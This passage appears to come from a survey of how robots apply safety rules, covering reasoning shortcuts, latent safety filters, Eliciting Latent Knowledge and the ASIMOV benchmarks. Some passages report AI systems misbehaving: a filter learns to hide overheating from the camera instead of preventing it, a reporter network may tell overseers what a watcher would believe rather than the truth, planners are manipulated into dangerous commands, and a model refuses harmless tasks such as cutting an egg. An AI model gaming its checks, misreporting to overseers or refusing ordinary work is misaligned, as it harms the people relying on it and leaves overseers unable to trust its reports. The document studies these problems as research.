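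Builders can also restrict what each part of the extractor receives. If the pedestrian detector gets only the part of the picture that shows the road, and the light detector gets only the traffic lights, neither can detect what the other receives, and only the correct one of the 27 remappings remains. In the 2023 experiments with complete data, separating the digits reduced the share of models with shortcuts from over 80% to zero. Separation failed when the training data contained only some pairs of digits. On a real street, somebody or something must first find the road, the lights and the people in the picture, which is much of the work the extractor was supposed to learn.

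Builders can estimate how many shortcuts a task allows before they train a model. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program that turns the condition for a shortcut into a logical formula and counts the formula's solutions. For the task of deciding whether an odd number of three bits are 1, it found 24 shortcuts with complete data and 192 with a single training example. The program requires each picture to have one definite combination of concepts, and it does not work for the real driving pictures.

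None of this has yet solved the problem on real roads. In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them on BDD-OIA, including labelled concepts, and none of the four had prevented all shortcuts. The other six, including training on several tasks, had no results on that dataset.

### Models that report their own ambiguity

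Builders who cannot remove a shortcut may still be able to find out which concepts it affects. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several extractors instead of one. Each must produce correct actions, and training rewards each new extractor for outputting different concepts from the earlier ones. The system then averages their outputs.

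Suppose one extractor reports every pedestrian as a red light and another reports every red light as a pedestrian. When shown a pedestrian, the first gives "red light" a score of 1 and the second gives "pedestrian" a score of 1, so each concept averages 0.5. Both extractors recognise green lights correctly, so the average for "green light" stays high when one is shown. An engineer can see from these averages which concepts to distrust, and an ambulance could be programmed to stop when "pedestrian" scores 0.5.

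A single extractor that treats its concepts as independent has trouble representing the same uncertainty. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to "pedestrian" and 0.5 to "red light", the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the car no longer stops reliably. The two extractors avoid this because each assigns a probability of 1 to there being a reason to stop, and they differ only in which reason they identify.

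On BDD-OIA, ordinary DeepProbLog had an average gap of 84% between its confidence in its concepts and their accuracy. BEARS reduced the gap to 58%, which is still far too high for anyone to read the scores as probabilities. For the concepts that decide between driving forward and stopping, which matter most in an emergency, BEARS reduced it from 75% to 14%.

The method needs no concept labels, but training time grows with the number of extractors, and the researchers used five to ten. It also helps builders decide what to label. On a task with coloured shapes, the researchers requested labels where the averaged extractors were least certain, and concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Accuracy levelled off at around 75% when they used an ordinary system's confidence scores or chose at random.

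BEARS cannot reveal a confusion that all the extractors share. If they all label pedestrians as red lights, their averaged prediction will be wrong but as confident as a single extractor's.

### Safety filters over unlabelled states

A reasoning shortcut attaches the wrong meaning to a named concept, but many modern robots use learned world models that have no named concepts. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Training rewards accurate prediction, often by requiring a third network to reconstruct the future image. The latent state may contain several hundred numbers, none of which stands for a person or a spilled drink, so a rule that begins with Person(x) cannot be evaluated on it directly.

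*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) proposes a way to impose a safety rule on such a model. People mark recorded images as failures or not, for example by whether the contents of a bag have spilled. A classifier then learns a function $\ell(z)$ of the latent state $z$ that is negative for failures and positive otherwise. The classifier is the labelling function, and "failure" is its only predicate.

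A robot that waits for $\ell$ to become negative has already spilled the contents. The researchers therefore use reachability analysis, a method from control theory that works backwards from failures to the states in which they have become unavoidable. With $f(z,a)$ for the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$, the value of a state is

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

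The value of a state is the worst safety score the robot will meet from then on if it always takes the safest action. In an invented example, an arm holds an open bag of sweets, and the classifier scores "bag upright" at 1, "bag tipping" at 0.4 and "sweets on the table" at −1. Tipping is not itself a failure. But if the bag is moving too fast for any action to save it, the sweets will end up on the table, so the value of the tipping state is min{0.4, −1} = −1. If the bag is upright and the arm can keep it that way, the value is 1.

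The latent safety filter checks each action that a person or another program proposes. If the predicted next state has a value $V$ safely above zero, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safest action it has found. Latent states have too many dimensions to calculate $V$ exactly, so the researchers approximate it with reinforcement learning inside the world model, which avoids further spills in the real world.

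They tested the filters in simulation and on a real robot arm, including with a person steering the robot and with controllers learned from demonstrations. The filters could prevent failures that engineers would struggle to describe with a formula, such as spilling a bag's contents or toppling cluttered objects. This is an advance over contact-force limits, which do not cover spills. But the filters lack the mathematical guarantees of classical reachability analysis, because the encoder, predictions, classifier and value function are all learned and can be wrong.

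Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that the filter may also confidently classify a dangerous state as safe when its training data did not contain the situation. Their version estimates how uncertain the world model's predictions are and sets a threshold by conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo. It then steers the robot away from states whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold, as well as from known failures. This protects against some unfamiliar hazards, but the robot will probably also avoid harmless unfamiliar situations, such as a resident wearing a new hat.

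A "failure" in this method is a property of a single state. This works for spills, but not for harm in the causal sense, which depends on what would otherwise have happened.

### When the state omits what the rule concerns

A classifier that uses only the latent state has the same limit as a monitor that uses only a detector's labels. If the encoder maps a failure and a safe situation to the same state, the classifier must give both the same output, however many failure labels it trains on. If 30% of the situations mapped to that state are failures, classifying the state as safe misses all of them, and classifying it as a failure is wrong for the other 70%.

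A world model trained by reconstruction can easily lose small details, because errors are scored by how much of the image they affect, regardless of the object's importance to its owner. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, a resident's hearing aid on the table might cover 12 pixels. If the model reconstructs bare table instead, at most 0.07% of the pixels are wrong. The same model may reproduce the pattern of the curtains accurately because they fill a quarter of the picture.

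Images can also lack the information needed to detect a failure. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied failures caused by heat, which an ordinary colour camera cannot measure. They found that a filter based on colour images alone could learn to keep the failure out of view instead of preventing it. Optimisation then produces a silent violation, in which a pot overheats but the latent states contain no sign of failure.

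Their remedy is to add another kind of sensor during training, so that the latent state has to carry information about heat. The robot can then work without the extra sensor, as long as its ordinary images and past actions contain enough clues. They demonstrated this on a real robot arm that had to keep a pot of wax from overheating. They also propose a measure for predicting when a filter will have this problem, based on how much information the observations carry about the failure.

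The method suits temperature because a thermometer gives the correct value. No instrument could do the same for consent, since a patient's nods and stiffening are unreliable evidence of her willingness.

### Goals that belong to another model

These failures are cases of a more general problem. A goal or rule uses the concepts of one model of the world, but an agent has to apply it using a model built from different concepts.

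De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its own model with a better one. If its utility function assigns values to the states of the old model, it assigns none to the states of the new one, and the agent cannot plan until somebody translates the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For models with a finite number of states, he proposes finding probabilistic maps between the old states and the new ones that make the two models match as closely as possible in what they predict and how they respond to actions. If new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$ with probability $\phi(i \mid j)$, its utility is

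$$U_{new}(j) = \sum_i \phi(i \mid j)\,U_{old}(i)$$

A care robot's old model might have two states for a resident at night: "in bed", with a utility of 0, and "fallen", with a utility of −10. Its new model adds "kneeling beside the bed". To the robot's sensors, kneeling looks more like a fall than like lying in bed, so the map between the models matches it to "fallen" with a weight of 0.8 and to "in bed" with a weight of 0.2. The new state gets a utility of −8, and the robot may interrupt a woman at her prayers every evening. The map can be the best possible match between the two models and still produce a bad result, because neither model's predictions include people's reasons for minding a fall.

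*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a possible mismatch between a person's concepts and a machine's. Wentworth argues that what people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, which they infer and never observe directly. For example, a resident's daughter wants her mother to be content, and judges whether she is from phone calls and photographs. The daughter wants this to be true, not just to believe it, so a robot that sent her cheerful pictures of a miserable woman would not give her what she wants. The robot's builders therefore cannot use the daughter's estimate as the goal. They need to find whatever in the robot's model corresponds to "content", and there may be nothing that does. Some human concepts may not even correspond to anything in the world. For example, a man may want his grandfather's ghost to be at peace, but a more accurate model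 will not contain a ghost.

The driving example has 26 wrong translations even though it is a very easy version of this problem, in which the car's designers and its extractor use the same four combinations. Marconato and colleagues note that nobody has yet explored shortcuts in which the learned concepts and the true ones belong to different spaces, the situation de Blanc and Wentworth describe.

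Wentworth hopes that many different minds and machines will arrive at the same useful concepts, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a variable $\Lambda$ in one agent's model must be translatable into another's. The variable must approximately satisfy two conditions for a set of observations of a scene. Once $\Lambda$ is known, the observations carry no further information about one another, and $\Lambda$ can still be worked out if any one observation is missing. If another agent predicts the same observations, and its own variables account for the connections between them, then it must have the information needed to compute $\Lambda$.

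"A body is in the chair" plausibly comes close to meeting these conditions. A camera, a thermal sensor and a pressure pad in the seat all give evidence of it, and any two of them are enough to decide. Consent to being lifted is a poor candidate, because the only evidence of it may be a single nod. The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the same observations, which a nurse and a robot without a sense of smell do not. It proves only that a translation exists, so the builders would still have to find it among the many functions of several hundred unlabelled numbers.

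Developers could try to learn from examples how to translate a model's internal state into ordinary language. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this approach using a second network, a "reporter", that reads the model's state and answers questions about it. People train the reporter on questions whose answers they know. One reporter that would do well in training translates what the model's state contains. Another predicts what a person looking at the evidence would conclude. Both give the same answer on every example that people have labelled correctly, so the training cannot distinguish them, just as training on actions could not distinguish a pedestrian from a red light. They give different answers when people are mistaken, for instance when a resident on camera seems to be asleep but is unconscious. Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method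 that would favour the translator even in the worst case, but they found a counterexample to each one they considered and left the problem open.

As a more modest step, a nursing home could have staff go into the room after the reporter has answered and check the resident's pulse and breathing. Training on such cases would penalise a reporter that only imitates someone watching the camera. Staff can establish whether she is unconscious by examining her more closely, but they have no comparable examination for whether she was willing.

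## Vision-language models as judges of rules in plain language

A nurse can apply the rule "do not harm a person" without being given definitions of Person or Harms. Some developers now try to get the same ability from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. They give the model the written rule, a picture of the scene and the instruction a robot is about to follow, and it outputs whether the instruction breaks the rule. With this method, developers don't have to build a detector or write a definition for each term.

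In 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of building Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English, which nobody knew how to program. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this objection in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and argue that vision-language models have removed the obstacle.

### From a written rule to a verdict

Sermanet's team at Google DeepMind calls a list of rules in ordinary language a constitution and places its full text at the start of the model's input. The picture, a sentence of context and the instruction follow, and the input ends with the question of whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, the context is that the model is a robot chef with a customer waiting, and the instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model outputs "true", along with a reason (fire), a safer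 instruction (turn the stove off first) and the number of the rule it applied.

The model assigns a probability to "true" and to "false" before it outputs either, and the researchers convert these probabilities into a violation score from 0% to 100%. In a demonstration over a video call, the score was 0% for using a knife on a banana and 92% for using it on a hand.

In Hutler and colleagues' harm ontology, someone has to enter the link between a missing walking frame and a fall. A vision-language model may supply that link without anyone entering it, because its training text includes a lot about how old people fall.

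The disadvantage is that one network now serves as both the labelling function and the ethical reasoner. After an accident, engineers cannot look up whether Person was false or the rule was wrong, because the program never stored a value for Person. They can read the model's printed reason, but the same network produced it, and it may not describe what determined the verdict.

### How hospital reports became questions

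To measure how good such verdicts are, Sermanet and colleagues built a set of test questions called ASIMOV. Some start from ordinary pictures that robots and people wearing cameras had recorded in homes and offices. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a change that would make a scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, each with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions. Context matters because cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw is reasonable for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler.

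Other questions come from a US system that collects injury reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. Gemini turned reports from 2023 into short first-person stories with possible actions. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the action is to forget to use the guard. To make questions harder, the researchers had a language model add a detail that should reverse the answer. A third group consists of moral dilemmas, some based on science fiction.

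Human raters then voted on whether instructions were undesirable. The part of the benchmark used for scoring contains 1,140 human labels, 789 of them for the automatically altered pictures. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that many of those questions can be answered without the picture. "Grab the chainsaw and swing it around", for example, is a bad instruction in almost any room. A model could score well on such questions without being able to connect the word "person" to an image. The researchers therefore also wrote 159 instructions by hand that can't be judged without the picture. "Place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is.

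Gemini wrote most of the questions, drafted the rules and, in most of the experiments, also applied them. The researchers used separate scenes for drafting rules and for testing, but a hazard that never appears in Gemini's output would be missing from both sets. The human votes are the main independent check.

### What the 84.3% measures

Gemini wrote a rule for each risky scene, and the researchers assembled these rules into constitutions. They also tried having a language model amend the rules automatically. The model invents a case in which a rule would give a bad result, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's First Law would forbid a robot to perform life-saving surgery because it injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

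The benchmark's alignment rate is the share of questions on which the model's verdict matches the human label. Sermanet and colleagues measured it in two modes. In normal mode, the model simply answers. In adversary mode, the researchers tell it that its sense of good and bad is reversed, but that it must still follow its constitution strictly. These are some of the results with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
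|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after 5 rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after 10 rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best result, 84.3%, and the rise from 68.7% to 80.6% through amendment are both averages of the two modes. Most of the gain came from adversary mode. In normal mode, the best-scoring constitution in the table was only 4.1 points better than no constitution at all, and the 32 unamended rules were 4.5 points worse. (The comparison slightly favours the constitutions, since without one the researchers had to ask whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question.)

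Adversary mode, which instructs the model to reverse its sense of good and bad, gives some idea of how much a verdict depends on the rule's wording. The reversal should not change the answer to whether a robot has left a fenced area, but it could change the answer to whether the robot has harmed someone, which is partly a value judgment. Reversing the model's values lowered its score by 20 points under Asimov's laws, which suggests that much of the decision under these three short laws depended on the model's own idea of harm. Under the 128 amended rules, the score fell by 6.8 points. Sermanet and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the longer text's extra detail, though a very long constitution may also have weakened the effect of the adversarial instruction.

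That constitution has about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues recommend constitutions partly because people can read and edit them, but they concede that this one is too long for that. A set of 32 amended rules with about 12,500 characters scored 82.3%, which seems a better compromise. Amendment can also lower scores, as it did for Asimov's laws, whose average fell from 75.1% to 67.7% after ten rounds.

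The researchers also tested the model as a second check on a robot's planner, using seven driving situations in which earlier researchers had manipulated a planner into issuing a dangerous command. Without a constitution or any special prompting, the model caught five of the seven commands, and with some constitutions it caught all seven. This is encouraging for the idea of a separate safety component, but every command in the test was dangerous, so a model that rejected everything would also have caught all seven.

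### Desirability and harm

The raters answered a question about desirability, which Sermanet and colleagues describe as broader than safety because it includes preferences. When the model has a constitution, it judges whether the instruction violates a rule. The scoring treats the two questions as equivalent, so a verdict of "violation" is correct if the raters found the instruction undesirable.

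Suppose the constitution is "Do no harm" and the instruction is to serve everyone's coffee cold. Raters would probably call this undesirable, but few people would call it harm. A model that applied the word correctly would output "no violation" and lose a point. Now suppose a robot catches a falling resident and bruises her arm. Raters would want the robot to catch her, but the catch can count as harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition if the default is that she remains unhurt, so a model that applied that definition would also lose a point. To agree with the raters in both cases, the model would have to use "harm" to mean "something people wouldn't want".

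The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal mode, higher than Asimov's laws. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the score may reflect the underlying model more than the constitution, since the three words carry so little information.

The benchmark is a fair test of behaviour, since a robot in a home should behave as people would like. But a care home may also have to show a regulator that its robot follows a particular rule, and agreement with raters about desirability is weak evidence of that. Majority votes also hide disagreement, because an instruction is labelled "undesirable" whether three out of five raters object or all five do.

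### Text, pictures and video

In September 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025). Its questions are more specific than whether an instruction is undesirable. They cover which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, and whether a proposed action would make it more or less likely. The answers are closer to the inputs that a causal definition of harm needs.

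The text part has 319 scenarios based on hospital reports. In one of them, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, then the leading models from three developers, chose the right type of injury from four options in 92.3% of cases on average. They were worse at predicting the effect of an action. The best accuracy on whether an action would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the risk was 74%, compared with 38% for always answering "no effect". The best accuracy on how severe the injury would be after the action was 66%.

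For the video part, the researchers used a video generator to make clips of 5 to 10 seconds in which a situation turns from safe to unsafe, along with confusing clips in which nobody is at realistic risk. All three model families were less accurate on video than on text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. It was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helped create the scenarios and may have benefited from that.

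A likely reason for the gap is that the text scenarios contain the result of perception. In the pill scenario, the model reads that a child has a pill in his mouth, whereas a camera might show a small boy with his hand near his face. Text questions therefore give the model much of what researchers in logical machine ethics gave their reasoners, a description in which somebody has already applied the difficult words. Because the clips and the written scenarios are different cases, the gap is only a rough measure of how much the need for perception reduces accuracy.

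Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment at which a robot could still have prevented the injury. This timing matters because a robot that recognises a fall correctly but a second too late cannot catch the person. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the clips.

The picture part tests rules about the robot's own body. Under one rule, each arm can carry 10 kilograms, heavier objects need both arms, and nothing over 20 kilograms may be lifted. The model must point to the objects it may pick up, and any point on a forbidden object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, even though these rules contain no moral terms. The model has to infer weight, heat or balance from appearance, and a photograph of a closed suitcase does not show whether it is full.

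Training reduced this problem considerably. The researchers trained a Gemini model for robots on 200 further examples to list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. The trained model had a lower violation rate than any of the large models. This procedure partly restores the separate labelling step that the single network had absorbed, and gives engineers a list of labels to check.

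The human labels also limit what ASIMOV-2.0 can test. The researchers removed text scenarios on which their raters disagreed, and kept a picture only if at least 80% of raters agreed that it contained a forbidden object. This is good practice for measuring errors, which requires right answers, but it also removes the cases in which people are unsure how a word applies. A high score is therefore no evidence of how a model handles open-textured terms outside their familiar uses.

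### Gemini Robotics ER 2

On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that plans a robot's tasks and passes the movements to a separate model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. It also calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model.

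The evidence comes from the developer's own tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces DeepMind's figures for detecting people within one metre:

| Model | Human proximity (1 m) | Following safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 95.9% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 51.1% | 47.2% |

If these figures are accurate, models have improved greatly since the tests of September 2025, and a general-purpose model can follow safety instructions almost as well as one designed for robots. The previous version, ER 1.6, was only a few months old. A care home cannot work out from a single percentage for proximity how often the robot would miss a person and how often it would stop when nobody is there.

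Speed is another limit, because the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second, according to Utomo. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could be outside the one-metre boundary in one image and touching the robot in the next. A robot that relied on this model alone could therefore hit a person it would have recognised in a still picture, so it would also need a faster sensor.

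Like a limit on contact force, "a person is within one metre" is a measurable substitute for a moral term. Stopping near people prevents many collisions, but a robot must come closer than a metre to lift a resident out of bed.

Google DeepMind released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the model. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) explains that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe requests to act, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores and refers readers to a separate technical report.

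Google DeepMind's conditions of use are more cautious than its announcements. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare, which would include lifting residents in a nursing home. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates ER 2, describes stopping for people as part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

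In November 2026, Google introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) describes as a model that converts images and language into actions. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports Google's claim that the model can identify hazards, refuse dangerous instructions and ask for help. It also describes earlier tests of robots by Robocurve, some of which used a doll in place of a baby. The robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of the tests, and in 88% when the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images. The article only summarizes these tests, but the difference is what one would expect if a robot's safety depended heavily on what it could see.

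### Turning a general rule into logic for one room

The guardrail systems RoboGuard (2025) and RoboSafe combine a language model with a formal check. The model turns general safety rules into precise conditions for the scene in front of the robot, and a program checks the robot's plan or actions against those conditions.

In the nursing home, the general rule might be "do not harm a person". The robot's map lists a resident $r$, her bed, a walking frame $w$ and a table. From this list, a language model might write the condition

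$$\Box\,\mathrm{WithinReach}(w, r)$$

which requires the frame to stay within the resident's reach at all times. The robot's plan is to push the frame to the wall, put the tray on the table and leave. A checker works through the steps, finds that WithinReach becomes false after the first one, and rejects the plan. It needs no idea of harm to do this.

Unlike asking for a single verdict, this approach lets engineers read the condition before the robot moves, and the check gives the same result every time for the same condition and plan. The language model also supplies the connection between frames and falls, so nobody has to enter it by hand.

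But the guarantee covers only the conditions that the model wrote. If the model writes that the tray must not be hot but includes no condition about the frame, the original plan passes. The checker may also approve a plan that harms the resident if the map omits or misplaces the frame, which is a silent violation.

Another weakness is that blocking an action when a check fails may not remove the danger. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety (2026)* reviews guardrails that use temporal logic or special rule languages to monitor a robot and block unsafe actions. It finds that they are effective against explicit hazards but stop the task, and that they struggle when the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from a change in the surroundings. For example, if a tea towel slips onto the hob while a robot is heating soup, blocking the robot's next action leaves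 the towel burning. The robot has to do something that was not in its plan.

### The same rule with different verdicts

A rule protects people reliably only if similar cases get similar verdicts. In Sermanet and colleagues' video-call demonstrations, the model allowed cutting a banana on one occasion but forbade it on another because it had classified the banana as fragile. It also forbade cutting an egg, under the rule "I should avoid harming living things".

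The researchers call the banana verdict a failure of common sense, which seems right, since whoever wrote a rule about fragile items was surely thinking of things like glasses. They treat the egg verdict as a moral judgement on which people disagree. A cook may find the violation absurd, while someone who objects to eating eggs may find it reasonable. A care home that wants its robot to cook eggs would have to amend the rule, and would probably discover this only when the robot refused.

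The choice of model also matters. On the injury questions, adding Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's alignment rate from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. The injury set has only 163 human labels, so these changes amount to a few questions and could be due to chance. Still, the two models' scores with the laws differ by 4.4 percentage points, so they must have given different verdicts on at least 4.4% of the questions. If they never made the same mistake, they differed on 20.4%, the sum of their error rates.

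An alignment rate doesn't measure consistency, because two judges who are each right on 86% of yes-or-no questions may disagree on anywhere from none to 28% of them. A direct test would give a model the same scene several times, with changes that should not affect the verdict, such as a different order of rules or a new camera angle, and count how often the verdict changed. Developers could reduce random changes by taking the majority of several answers, but this would not correct an error that the model makes consistently, such as classifying bananas as fragile.

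People also apply words like "harm" inconsistently, and a model would be useful if it did so no more often than a nurse does. But robots that run the same model would all make the same mistakes, while different nurses tend to make different ones. A manufacturer could also change every robot's verdicts at once by replacing the model, without changing the wording of the rule.

### Do these models solve grounding?

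The case for using vision-language models as judges is strongest for terms that a robot's model used to lack. A vision-language model can respond to any word in any scene, and when the scene is described to it, its responses usually match people's judgments. Twenty years ago, no hand-built system could have done this for objects as varied as pills, chainsaws and mandolines.

Vision-language models still make perception errors, as the results for video show. A verdict of "no violation" looks the same whether nobody was in the way or the model missed somebody.

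A model can also reach the right verdict by the wrong criterion. A model that rejects an instruction because it mentions a chainsaw will agree with the raters when the instruction is dangerous, but not when it is to unplug the chainsaw. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but the model may have no separate concept that engineers could compare with labels. The researchers' method of adding a detail that should reverse the answer is a good way to look for such criteria, because a model that responds only to the chainsaw won't change its verdict.

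The input may not contain the information needed to judge consent. One constitution that Gemini generated says the robot should "obtain consent before performing any actions". A nod in a picture is not enough to determine whether a robot has met that rule. A model can still output a verdict, but it will be a guess based on how such scenes usually turn out. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid a robot from catching a falling person who had not agreed to it first.

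A vision-language model will also apply a moral term when the term's meaning is unsettled. If the care robot shuts a drawer on a resident's prosthetic hand, the model will classify the event as harm or as damage to property, even though nobody with the standing to decide the question has done so. A hand-built system may have no entry for the case, but its builders can at least discover the gap. The model's violation score could serve as a warning if it stayed near 50% in cases that divide people. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to keep the questions on which their raters disagree, but ASIMOV-2.0 removes them.
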